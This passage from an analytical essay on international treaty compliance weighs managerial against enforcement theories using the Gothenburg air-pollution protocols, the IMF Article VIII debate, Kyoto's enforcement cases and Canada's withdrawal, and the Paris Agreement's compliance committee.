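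Strict rules did not keep newcomers away either, since membership of the seven treaties grew by an average of 308 percent. That figure slightly overstates their appeal, because a treaty that starts with five members has room to quadruple in size, unlike one that starts with nearly every country. Downs recommends starting small only when the first members gain a good deal from cooperating among themselves, as he thought the countries signing the land mine treaty would. An agreement among European states to outlaw female circumcision would achieve little, because the countries that most needed to change would be outside it.

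### Testing the managerial causes on air pollution

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 allows a more direct test of ambiguity, incapacity and lack of time as causes of noncompliance. It is one of several agreements under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, mostly in Europe. Each party accepted ceilings for 2010 on its emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides (NOx), ammonia and volatile organic compounds. Because each pollutant has a numerical limit and a deadline, anyone can see which states complied and by how much the others missed.

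Managerial causes explain little of why many states missed a ceiling. The treaty's language is clear, and the parties have never disagreed about what it requires. They had eleven years to prepare. Unexpected developments after 1999 account for only a small part of the shortfalls. Capacity shows no positive effect in regressions of each party's results on the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness or on income per head. When the regressions also control for differences between the four pollutants, more capable states did significantly worse.

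The same pattern appears in a larger set of 176 national targets from Gothenburg and four earlier protocols signed from 1985 onwards. These regressions also control for the size of the cut each target required, so the pattern does not simply reflect rich countries accepting harder targets. One extra point on the World Bank's scale, roughly the difference between Portugal and Finland, was associated with a result that was worse by about 11 percent of the target.

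One possible reason why a better government would comply less is that capacity helps it pursue what it most wants, which may not be compliance. For years, Norway wanted oil revenue more than it wanted to comply with its NOx ceiling. A 1999 study estimated that meeting the ceiling would cost 200 to 300 million kroner a year, and experts warned repeatedly that the country would miss it. Officials proposed a tax on NOx several times without success, while other capable officials helped the oil and gas industry expand, which raised emissions.

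Norway's breach seems to support the enforcement theory, since a rich state broke a clear rule that was costly to keep. But Norway introduced a NOx tax in 2007, too late for the deadline, even though the protocol had no strong penalty to fear. *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Tveit 2018) concludes that neither theory explains the episode well. Norwegian politicians may have felt the obligation more strongly as the deadline approached. That would be a form of the sense of legal duty that Chayes and Chayes describe, but it came too late to produce compliance.

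A state could also miss its ceiling after cutting its emissions substantially. In 1999, Germany's NOx emissions were 83 percent above its ceiling for 2010. By 2010 it had cut them by about a third, but they were still 23 percent above the ceiling. A compliance rate would rank Germany below a state that complied without any effort because its emissions were already below its ceiling in 1999.

Results from one protocol among mostly wealthy states can disprove the claim that these three causes explain most noncompliance everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence about poor states. Few parties to the European protocols were as short of staff and data as the developing countries in Chayes and Chayes's ozone example. Incomes did vary considerably among the parties, and Ukraine's income per head was less than a tenth of Luxembourg's in the period of the first sulphur protocol, but they would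 vary much more under a worldwide treaty.

The Gothenburg Protocol also provides no test of whether penalties work, because none of its parties faced a strong one. Every party met its sulphur ceiling anyway, though the ceilings may have required little beyond what the parties were already doing.

### Do treaties constrain their members or only screen them?

A treaty constrains its members if joining changes their behavior, and screens them if the states that join would have behaved the same way anyway. The most detailed dispute over how to tell the two apart concerns a monetary treaty, for which the data are unusually good.

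International Monetary Fund (IMF) members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. They cannot withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not reward states for signing or punish them for not signing. Simmons argued in 2000 that governments sign to reassure investors, since breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. After controlling for economic conditions, she estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments.

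von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, and the others did so in 76 percent. But most of the change came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the last four years beforehand. In that period they already behaved like countries that had signed, and even decades earlier they had restricted payments less than the countries that never did.

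The IMF's procedure helps explain this. Its staff first urge a government to lift its restrictions, and usually suggest signing only after it has done so. Comparing signatories with other countries is therefore like comparing the health of patients who chose to take a new drug with that of patients who chose not to.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as economic growth, but not directly for a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for who signs, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among non-signatories. If the unexplained part of signing is correlated with the unexplained part of restrictions, a hidden factor is probably affecting both. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so something unmeasured probably made countries both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict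 payments. Among non-signatories the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. After this adjustment, the estimated effect of signing peaked at about half of Simmons's figure and faded quickly. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. A recession may later tempt even a sincere government to break its promise, and those consequences may then deter it. They also suggested that a government might lift its restrictions early because it intends to sign and wants to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before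 the signature. Von Stein had already considered this possibility and doubted it, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, when a government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to relax.

Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections are stronger. One variable in von Stein's signing equation marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted perfectly that the country was a signatory. This type of model cannot give reliable estimates when that happens, and von Stein's put the probability of signing above 99.9999 percent for 1,232 observations. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for hidden factors from von Stein's model, the estimated effect for countries that had restricted payments the year before rose only from about 10 to 14 percentage points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came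 from other choices, especially how each had accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

For their own estimate, they paired countries that had been similar over four years, including in how often they restricted payments, but only one of which then signed. To capture political will, they also matched the countries on whether they had opened their economies to foreign capital and joined the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their partners to have restrictions. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error ranged from 4 to 43 points. Only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they examined had a suitable partner, so the result leaves out about a third of them. Matching also cannot account for differences that nobody measured, which was von Stein's original concern.

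Article VIII probably constrained some of its members, since even the lowest of these estimates is not zero for a country that has only just lifted its restrictions. But the raw 50-point gap between signatories and others greatly exaggerates the effect, and reasonable choices of method can halve or double the remaining estimate.

Air pollution treaties offer a second test, closer to climate. Under both theories, members of a treaty should meet its targets more often than non-members do. The managerial explanation is that the treaty constrains them, while the enforcement explanation is that states join when the target is easy. If the enforcement explanation is right, members' advantage should shrink or disappear once the analysis controls for how ambitious each target was. *Screening or constraining?* (Tveit, Hovi and Stiansen 2023) tested this on three protocols from the same family as Gothenburg.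 Members' advantage remained after the controls, and the paper concludes that the protocols did constrain them.

This is among the better statistical evidence for the managerial theory, because these protocols have no strong penalties. But many of their members also belonged to the European Union, which had directives on some of the same pollutants and uses both assistance and legal enforcement. A comparison of the EU directives with the 1988 protocol on NOx suggests that the directives reduced emissions considerably between 1989 and 1996 and that the protocol reduced them little or not at all. A treaty without penalties may look effective when its members are also subject to better-enforced rules with the same aim.

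### Who joined Kyoto, and what happened to emissions

The same problem is more acute in the climate treaties. Strict commitments are harder to evade than loose ones, but they may keep out the countries whose behaviour is furthest from what the treaty requires (von Stein 2008, *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*).

Kyoto's numerical limits were of the stricter kind, and the cost of meeting them varied considerably between countries. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified at the time, with the European Union, Japan, Russia and Canada, which had. Opposition to ratification was stronger where the target was more demanding. If cost alone had decided who joined, the limits would have bound mainly the countries that could meet them cheaply, and the protocol would have been shallower in practice than its text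 implied.

Factors other than cost also influenced ratification. McLean and Stone found that European countries ratified together and offered most of the other participants a separate reward for joining, such as membership of the European Union. A government that ratifies to enter the EU may not want to cut emissions, so its ratification is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. Under the enforcement theory, the reward can be counted as a penalty for staying out, because a country that refused to ratify risked losing it. But this may explain little about compliance if the country receives the reward for ratifying and keeps it whatever its emissions.

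To estimate how a treaty affected emissions, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. In *Assessing the effectiveness of global air-pollution treaties on CO2 emissions*, Slechten and Verardi (2014) used data on 150 countries from 1970 to 2008 to test whether a country's carbon dioxide emissions fell as it ratified more air-pollution agreements. They measured each country's emissions relative to its own average and the world trend. This removes permanent differences between countries, such as climate or coal reserves, and shocks that hit all countries in the same year, such as a jump in the oil price. By this measure, emissions fell by a similar amount with each additional agreement a country ratified.

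The result covers agreements in general and does not isolate Kyoto's effect. It is also open to von Stein's objection. If a country's voters become more concerned about the environment, the country may both ratify more treaties and burn less coal. Because the method controls only for permanent differences between countries, its estimate of the treaties' effect would include that drop in coal use.

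Trade adds a complication that the IMF data did not have. If a steelworks closes in a country with an emission limit and its customers buy from a country without one, the first country's emissions fall, but global emissions may not. Economists call this leakage. Leakage can make a treaty look deep in a country-by-country comparison, because members' emissions diverge from non-members', even when the treaty achieves little for the climate. Under Kyoto this could happen without any country breaking a rule. A full estimate of Kyoto's effect would therefore have to count emissions from producing a country's imports as well as emissions within its borders.

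### Why the same numbers fit both theories

Even a perfect estimate of how much a treaty constrains its members would settle only part of the dispute. If signing Article VIII makes a government less likely to restrict payments, the government may feel bound by its promise or may fear for its reputation with investors, and both explanations predict the same effect.

Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, points out that the reputational account assumes that people think worse of a government for breaking a treaty than for breaking an ordinary political promise. She cites survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. If this holds outside surveys, legal duty and the fear of a penalty are partly the same reason to comply, because the penalty comes from the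 public's belief in the duty.

The data are more useful for refuting the stronger claims of each theory. The European air-pollution record contradicts the managerial claim that incapacity and ambiguity explain most failures to comply, at least among fairly rich states. If the 2023 result holds up once EU law is accounted for, it also contradicts the enforcement claim that treaties without strong penalties only attract states that would have complied anyway. None of these datasets compares deep treaties that differ only in their penalties, which is where the theories disagree most.

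## The Kyoto record: suspensions, missed targets and Canada's exit

Kyoto allows a rough comparison of this kind within a single treaty. The enforcement branch could immediately shut a country out of the international carbon market for keeping faulty emission accounts, but if a country emitted too much, the branch could only shrink its allowance for a later period. Six countries lost access to the market between 2008 and 2011, and all six regained it after the branch accepted their corrections. The branch never shrank a country's allowance, and Canada, which was far over its limit, left the protocol before anyone could judge its compliance.

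### How the compliance system worked

Each developed country received an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012, divided into permits to emit one tonne each. The legal scholar Brunnée, in *The Kyoto Protocol* (2003), describes limits that ranged from 8 percent below a country's 1990 emissions to 10 percent above them. A country that emitted more than its allowance could buy spare permits from another country, or credits from projects that cut emissions abroad.

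Emissions trading made accurate accounting more important. Brunnée points out that a government might sell permits it would later need, which would push total emissions above the total allowance. A draft decision from the UNFCCC, the secretariat that serves the climate treaties, therefore let countries trade only if they met the reporting rules. Each country needed a national system for estimating its emissions, an annual emissions inventory, and an electronic registry to track its permits. It also had to keep some permits in reserve.

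Teams of expert reviewers checked all this, but they could not declare a breach. If a team and the government could not resolve a problem, the team recorded a "question of implementation", which went to the Compliance Committee. A government could also raise a question about itself or, with evidence, about another country.

The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) gave each of the committee's two branches ten members: one from each of the UN's five regions, one from the small island states, two more from developed countries and two from developing ones. They served as individuals, and those in the enforcement branch needed legal experience. If the members could not agree, a decision required three quarters of the votes. In the enforcement branch it also required a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the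 others. Brunnée explains that many developed countries would not have let countries without emission limits control the verdicts. The enforcement branch had little discretion over penalties, because the rules fixed a consequence for each kind of breach.

An ordinary case was supposed to take about 35 weeks, according to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. In the faster procedure for cases about market access, the country had four weeks to submit a written defence and could ask for a hearing. After a preliminary finding, it had another four weeks to respond, and the branch then had two weeks to make a final decision.

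A country could appeal only against a ruling on its emission limit, and only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process. The appeal went to the meeting of all the parties, and the ruling stood unless and until a three-quarters majority voted to send the case back. As at the World Trade Organization, a losing country could not block the decision by itself.

The committee itself had capacity problems. Four of the enforcement branch's six meetings between November 2011 and October 2012 lacked a quorum, and the branch had to collect the missing votes electronically. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) attributes the missing quorums to late withdrawals by members, and criticizes the UN for not paying every member's travel costs.

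### What each kind of breach cost

When a country's accounts were faulty, the enforcement branch declared it in breach and gave it three months to submit a plan explaining what had gone wrong and setting out repairs that would take no more than a year. If the fault also meant that the country failed to meet the conditions for trading, the branch suspended it from the carbon market until it had fixed the problem.

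A country that exceeded its emissions limit first had a grace period, during which it could keep buying permits and credits. This period ended 100 days after the expert reviews of the final year were due to finish. If the country was still over its limit, the branch had to deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. The country also had to submit an action plan for meeting its next limit. It could still buy permits, but it could not sell them until it had shown that it would meet that limit.

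The extra 0.3 tonnes was meant to discourage countries from postponing their cuts, and it works like interest on a loan. If a country borrows a tonne from a period five years ahead and repays 1.3 tonnes, the rate is about 5.4 percent a year. Suppose a government gives each year's costs 0.95 times the weight of the previous year's. The cost of cutting 1.3 tonnes in five years then counts only slightly more than the cost of cutting one tonne today, since 1.3 × 0.95⁵ is about 1.01. Such a government loses almost nothing by postponing its cuts. A government that expects clean energy to become cheaper, or doubts that it will still be in office, would do better to wait.

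Negotiators had considered other penalties, including payments into a compliance fund. Brunnée also reports that Australia, Japan and Russia wanted a system that was only "politically binding". This fits Downs's suggestion that governments sometimes prefer weak penalties.

### The enforcement cases

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases. The table shows the eight that arose during the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012. The branch later took up a second case against Ukraine and one each against Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

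| Country | Breach and apparent cause | Consequence | Time to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Could not show that its system for estimating emissions would survive staffing changes | Suspended 17 April 2008 | 7 months |
| Canada | Permit registry not ready, because procurement started late | None, since the registry was ready before the ruling of 15 June 2008 | 2 months from the start of the case |
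| Croatia | Claimed a larger allowance than reviewers accepted, in a dispute over which rule applied | Suspended 26 November 2009 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | Inadequate system for estimating emissions, probably from weak administration | Suspended 28 June 2010 | 7 months |
| Romania | The same | Suspended 27 August 2011 | 10 months |
| Ukraine | The same | Suspended 12 October 2011 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | The same | Suspended 21 December 2011 | 10 months |
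| Slovakia | Parts of its estimating system failed during a review | Declared in breach 17 August 2012 but not suspended | Repair plan accepted after 2 months |

Greece was the first country to lose access to the market. In the first half of 2007, its environment ministry took over the technical work on the emissions inventory from a contractor, and by early 2008 it had handed part of that work to another. The reviewers happened to arrive during the first change. They could not tell who was responsible for what or whether the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they had no chance to meet the new staff. Greece had also submitted its 2005 inventory more than seven months late.

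At a hearing in March 2008, Greece described its new arrangements. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) shows that the branch acknowledged the progress but doubted that the system would keep working after another change of staff. On 6 March, the branch found Greece in breach by consensus. Greece then submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch replied that one on-time inventory did not prove that the system worked. On 17 April, it confirmed the finding by eight votes to one and suspended Greece.

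Greece sent a repair plan on 16 July. The branch did not meet to discuss it until October, when it rejected the plan for giving too little information. Greece revised the plan, and the branch restored Greece's access on 13 November (Climate Litigation Database, *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*). Greece had spent nearly three of the seven months waiting for the branch to meet. The committee later proposed that the branch try to assess such plans within four weeks.

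### Help, publicity or lost sales

The managerial theory explains well how most of these breaches began. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania seem to have had weak administrations, and none had an obvious reason to want a bad inventory system. The repairs also relied on managerial methods, since each government had to diagnose the problem, write a plan and report on its progress while outside experts advised the enforcement branch. Huggins (2015) argues in *The Desirability of Depoliticization* that expert review teams provided much of the help countries received in complying, although the rules had given that role mainly to the facilitative branch.

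But the suspended countries also had money at stake. Emissions in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had fallen far below the limits when communist-era industry collapsed, so these countries had surplus permits to sell. Ukraine asked for reinstatement in January 2012, before it had carried out everything in its own plan, and the branch made it wait until March. Lithuania asked in June, was refused in July, and succeeded in October after reviewers had inspected its system. The branch fixed the moment of reinstatement to the second, so Romania, for example, could trade again from 10:42:59 Greenwich Mean Time on 13 July 2012.

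The branch declared Slovakia in breach but did not suspend it, and Slovakia submitted a repair plan five weeks after the ruling. The suspended countries took longer: Ukraine eight weeks, Romania ten, Greece thirteen and Lithuania fourteen. Slovakia's is only one case, but it shows that a country could respond quickly without losing access to the market. However, its fault was also milder, and it could see that other countries had been suspended.

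Canada's registry case is better evidence that publicity mattered. Canada began procuring a registry only in July 2007, and the reviewers reported in April 2008 that it still had no working one. The technical assessment that cleared the new registry came out on 12 June, two days before the hearing. The branch dropped the case but included a sentence in its decision saying that Canada had been in breach when the reviewers reported. The sentence carried no penalty, yet Canada formally asked the branch to delete it. The government evidently cared about being called a violator, at least when it had already fixed the problem.

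Croatia was the only suspended country with a clear interest in its breach. In 2006 the parties to the 1992 convention allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions baseline. Croatia also used the higher baseline to calculate its Kyoto allowance, which would have given it about 17 million extra permits over five years. The branch ruled that it could not. Croatia appealed, withdrew the appeal in 2011, and accepted the reviewers' figures only in December of that year. Under the managerial theory, this could be seen as an honest dispute over an ambiguous rule. But it was also the case where the country had the most to gain from its reading of the rule, and it took more than twice as long to resolve as any other in the table.

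These cases suggest that weak administration caused most of the breaches, and that help and the prospect of trading again both contributed to the repairs. They cannot show how much each contributed, because suspension and help usually came together. The repairs were also cheap compared with cutting emissions, because a government could meet the conditions by hiring staff, assigning responsibilities and correcting its figures.

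### The branch that was meant to help

The facilitative branch could offer advice, arrange financial and technical help, and make recommendations. The UNFCCC lists only one referral to it, concerning several developed countries. In May 2006 South Africa, then chairing the developing countries' negotiating group, complained that fifteen countries had not submitted reports, due that January, on their progress towards their limits. For most of the fifteen, the branch could not reach the three-quarters majority it needed either to proceed or to drop the case, so it took no action.

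Late reporting continued even after the parties had expressed concern. By October 2008 Luxembourg was almost three years late with a required report on its climate policies, and the committee noted the delay "with increasing concern", according to the UNFCCC. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in the world, so poverty cannot explain the delay.

The branch was also supposed to warn countries likely to miss their emission limits. But it did not agree on working arrangements for these warnings until February 2012, when less than eleven months of the five-year period remained. A background paper had raised concerns about Austria, Canada, Croatia and Italy. The branch decided it had too little information to act on three of them, and issued its first early warning to Canada.

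On 9 February 2012, two months after Canada gave notice of withdrawal, the branch wrote to Canada that its emissions were on course to be 21 percent above the base year, although its limit was 6 percent below. The branch asked whether Canada wanted advice or a discussion. Canada replied on 5 April that there was "little value in further engagement", because it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance. The chairperson answered in May that Canada was still a party and that the branch intended to publish the letters. Canada agreed to publication, and the branch closed the matter in October, as the UNFCCC records.

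The exchange came too late to be a fair test of whether advice can change a government's course. But advice could have helped only if the government had still wanted to comply, because Canada could already understand its obligations and measure its emissions. Its limit was a single number that the government had known since 1997. Canada had also told reviewers that it did not plan to make much use of the carbon market to meet the limit.

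### Why the penalty for excess emissions was weak

The main penalty for excess emissions was a deduction from a country's allowance for the second period, but governments had not yet negotiated limits for that period when they wrote the rules in 2001. A country that expected a deduction could ask for a larger allowance to make up for it, or refuse a limit altogether, which would leave nothing to deduct from.

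The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a survey of climate research by a UN panel, summarises Barrett's argument that a country could also miss its second limit, carry the debt into a third period, and keep postponing indefinitely. If the rate stayed at 1.3, a tonne postponed twice would become 1.69 tonnes, but the country would still not have made the cuts. The rules left the rate for later periods to a future amendment.

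The legal status of the penalties was uncertain too. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so the country most likely to face a penalty could have avoided it by not ratifying. Instead, the parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision at their first meeting, in Montreal in December 2005. The draft of that decision, the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), included a promise to consider an amendment that Saudi Arabia had proposed, but the parties never adopted one.

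Brunnée had argued in 2003 that it would matter little whether the penalties were legally binding. She thought a government determined to resist a penalty would do so either way, and that an ordinary decision at least covered every party. The suspensions partly support her, because the parties controlled the carbon market and could keep a country out without its consent. The deduction, however, depended on the country accepting another emissions limit.

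Finally, Article 27 allowed any party to withdraw on one year's notice once the protocol had been in force for that party for three years. The protocol set no penalty for leaving, and the committee could not act against a country that had left.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002. On 12 December 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. The UN received the formal notice on 15 December, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, sixteen days before the end of the first commitment period.

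Kent said Kyoto could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. He also blamed an earlier Liberal government for accepting a limit without taking steps to meet it. To comply at that stage, he argued, Canada would have to take every vehicle off its roads or spend about C$14 billion on permits and credits from abroad. That sum was an estimate of the cost of complying. Some news reports called it a penalty, but Kyoto had no fines.

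The actual penalty would have been severe on paper. With emissions 21 percent above the base year and a limit 6 percent below it, Canada was exceeding its limit by 27 percent of base-year emissions each year. Over five years, the excess would total 135 percent of one year's base emissions, or about 175 percent after applying the penalty rate of 1.3. If Canada had accepted the same limit for another five years, deducting that amount would have turned a 6 percent cut into a cut of about 41 percent. A government that had missed the first limit would probably not have accepted that.

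But Canada could have escaped the deduction without leaving the protocol, by missing its limit and then refusing a limit for the second period. Withdrawal mainly spared it a public declaration that it had broken the treaty. The same government had objected in 2008 to a sentence about a brief breach that it had already repaired, so it may have wanted to avoid a much more serious finding. Chayes and Chayes emphasise the discomfort of openly breaking a treaty. If that discomfort played a part, it led Canada to leave lawfully and did nothing to reduce its emissions.

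Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part throughout the first period complied, though nine needed permits or credits from abroad to do so.

### The second commitment period

Japan and Russia had said before Canada's announcement that they would not accept limits for a second period. New Zealand made the same decision in November 2012 and set itself a target outside the protocol. All three remained parties to Kyoto. Governments met in Doha that December to adopt limits for 2013 to 2020, but only "a number of Parties" among the developed countries, in the words of the resulting UNFCCC decision, made new commitments.

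Most of the countries that did accept limits belonged to the European Union. The EU had already passed laws to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020 and accepted the same figure under Kyoto, so its members took on little that EU law did not already require. Three quarters of the parties also had to ratify the new limits, which did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. If any country had owed a deduction from the first period, the deduction would have come out of an allowance that was not legally in force until that day.

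Barrett attributes this record to penalties that had no force. He argued in 2003, before the protocol took effect, that countries that found their limits hard to meet would bargain for larger allowances or leave, and that Kyoto had no way of dealing with those that refused to cooperate. Canada left, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand avoided new limits without penalty under the treaty. These outcomes support his argument, but they do not show that stronger penalties would have worked, because a country that expected them might have refused to join.

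The managerial explanation is that threats drove countries away from a treaty that needed more members. The IPCC cites the lawyer Shinya Murase, who considered sanctions highly undesirable when Kyoto covered only about a third of global emissions. Some evidence supports this view, since Japan and Russia had resisted binding penalties from the start and both later refused new limits. But both complied in the first period, so neither was escaping a penalty it had already incurred. Japan's main objection, like Canada's, was that the largest emitters had no limits. A country can object to this because it fears losing business to competitors or thinks the arrangement unfair, and neither reason depends on how the treaty punishes violators.

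Brunnée argues for a third possibility, that penalties can work only after governments see a treaty's rules as legitimate. The complaints about the United States and China suggest that Kyoto's rules had not gained that legitimacy. Her account helps explain why some governments refused to continue, but it is hard to test because the clearest sign that a government considers a treaty illegitimate is often that it leaves.

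Canada's later conduct is a partial test of the managerial explanation. Canada stayed in the negotiations, and in its letter of April 2012 the government said that it stood by its pledge under the Copenhagen Accord, a 2009 political agreement with no penalties. The pledge was to cut emissions to 607 million tonnes by 2020, and the government expected existing measures to deliver about a quarter of the necessary reductions. This target was slightly above Canada's 1990 emissions, so it was easier than the Kyoto limit. Canada still missed it, emitting more than 650 million tonnes in 2020 even though the pandemic had reduced travel and industrial output.

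## The Paris record: missing reports, reminders and national pledges

Most parties to the Paris Agreement do what it requires, though usually late, even without Kyoto's penalties. By 10 July 2026, 149 of the 194 parties had submitted the pledge due in February 2025. The new pledges have hardly changed how much warming researchers expect. The United States was one of the few countries to submit on time, but it has since left the agreement.

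### What the agreement requires

The Paris Agreement requires parties to submit a pledge but not to achieve it. A government therefore breaks the agreement if it submits nothing, but not if it adopts serious policies and still misses its target.

Each party must also submit a transparency report every two years. It contains an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and the information others need to track progress towards its pledge. Developed countries must also list the money, technology and training they have given to poorer ones. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, so only 119 of the 194 parties have a firm deadline.

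A team of experts compares each report with the reporting guidelines and recommends corrections, but it may not judge whether the party's pledge is adequate. EnviroNews Nigeria describes these reviews as facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty. Other governments also question the party, first in writing and then at a session where it presents its progress. Every party has to take part. If a party's report is more than a year late, the UN secretariat must arrange for the party to face questions without the report.

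Expert review and questioning by other governments are both slow. In June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports over four days, a record according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). By mid-November, 140 parties had submitted a first report and experts had reviewed 112 of these, but only 80 parties had answered questions from other governments. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so most parties to the Paris Agreement will reach that deadline before other governments have questioned them about their first.

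The Paris compliance committee has twelve members, two from each of the UN's five regions, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. It opens a case when a party fails to submit a pledge or a compulsory report, or to take part in the session where other parties question it about its progress. It can then talk to the party, put it in touch with funding bodies, recommend an action plan, or issue a finding of fact. It cannot examine what a pledge contains or whether the party achieved it.

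The committee has even less power over inaccurate reports. If expert reviews reveal "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the guidelines, it may discuss them only with the party's consent. According to the committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), members had received 43 expert reviews by July 2026 but were still working out what "significant and persistent" meant. Under Kyoto, reviewers could send an unresolved problem to the enforcement branch whether or not the government agreed. A government that falsified its emissions, as the Soviet Union falsified its whale catches, could refuse to discuss the figures with the Paris committee. But the expert reviews are public, so other governments and journalists could confront it.

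### Fifteen months of reminders

The committee's first heavy workload came in 2025. Dunne (2025) counted 13 new climate pledges for 2035 by the deadline of 10 February, although the committee's later figures imply 18. The countries that missed the deadline produce 83 percent of global emissions. In early April, the committee opened cases on 171 parties over missing pledges and on 37 over missing reports (Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee, 2025). It wrote to each party and proposed a reply date of 22 September. The table follows the cases through the committee's next four meetings.

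| End of meeting | Pledges submitted | Pledges missing | Parties missing a compulsory report | Parties that had not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 24 of 195 | 171 | 37 | Letters not yet sent |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 of 195 | 163 | 33 | Not stated |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 of 195 | 130 | 28 | Over 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 of 194 | 55 | 15 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 of 194 | 45 | 14 | 12 |

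In July 2026, 14 of the 119 parties with a firm deadline were still missing a compulsory report, and the other 105 had reported in full. Of the 75 least developed countries and small island states, 28 had also submitted a report, though they did not have to.

UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports 208 cases. There were 171 pledge cases and 37 report cases, and some parties had one of each. *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026), from the American think tank C2ES, mistakenly reports that 208 parties had failed to meet their obligations. The agreement had only 195 parties at the time.

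More pledges arrived before COP31, the annual climate summit, which Turkey hosted in Antalya in November 2026. A draft of the summit's main decision, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put the total at 163 on 9 November. A later UNFCCC draft put it at 167 on 18 November, leaving 27 parties without a pledge. Governments adopted neither draft, but their disagreement was about other parts of the text.

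The committee has struggled to decide what to do about parties that do not answer. In March 2026 it decided to write individually to the 28 that were still silent, asking them to explain themselves or meet with it. According to its *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026), members also discussed naming those that stayed silent, but they disagreed and put off the decision. In July, when 12 parties were still silent, members disagreed again. They invited the 12 to talks at the next meeting, from 1 to 4 September, and agreed to discuss there whether to name them in the annual report, depending on how they responded. The *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) for the September meeting lists both consultations with late parties and the annual report.

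Naming the 12 would reveal only which of the countries without a pledge had ignored their letters, since the public registry already shows which countries have not submitted one. Kyoto's facilitative branch had gone further in 2012, when it published its correspondence with Canada. In the managerial theory, public exposure is the main pressure left when offers of help fail, and the Paris committee had twice been unable to agree on a mild form of it.

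The committee also lacks money. It consulted parties that had missed deadlines online because it could not pay for meetings in person, and voluntary contributions from a few governments partly fund its legal support staff. Governments have asked it to review its working rules and recommend changes by November 2027.

### Incapacity or unwillingness

The committee published the reasons that late parties gave, but not which parties gave each reason or how many did. The table sorts the reasons by how well incapacity explains them.

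| Reasons parties gave | Does incapacity explain them? |
|---|---|
| No working emissions inventory, missing data, too little expertise in modelling | Yes, mainly in poor countries |
| Too little money, late money, slow replies from the bodies that help prepare pledges and reports | Yes, for countries that depend on this support |
| War, occupation, political instability | Yes, though technical aid would not solve the problem |
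| Changes of government or staff, slow hiring and purchasing, poor coordination between ministries | Partly, because governments decide how many people to assign |
| Long internal approvals and public consultation | Not necessarily, since delay can hide a dispute about the pledge itself |

No party is recorded as saying that it was unwilling to submit a pledge, but an unwilling government would be unlikely to say so and could easily blame slow approvals instead. Which countries were late is therefore better evidence than the explanations they gave.

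Many of the late countries were neither poor nor short of experts. According to campaigners' analysis in Scoop's *COP30*, the European Union and nine other members of the G20, the group of large economies, had no new pledge in place at the end of September 2025. The nine included China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Niklas Höhne, who co-founded a group that rates climate policies, told Borenstein (2025) that he expected India to wait until other large emitters had gone first. Waiting to see what others offer is a bargaining tactic. The EU was late because its governments argued for months about their 2040 target, and they settled the 2035 pledge only on 5 November. Azerbaijan had promised an ambitious plan in time for the 2024 summit, which it hosted, but still had not produced one the following year, Changemakr reports.

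Incapacity becomes a more plausible explanation later on. By the end of 2025, many of the governments with missing reports had small emissions and little money, especially in Africa, though Egypt, the Philippines and Vietnam had not reported either. Of the four parties that consulted the committee that autumn, some said they had received support and others said it was not enough. Money should now be less of an obstacle, because a scheme for building reporting capacity has secured funds for every developing country's first two transparency reports, according to C2ES (2025). But the funds may still arrive late, and late money was one of the complaints.

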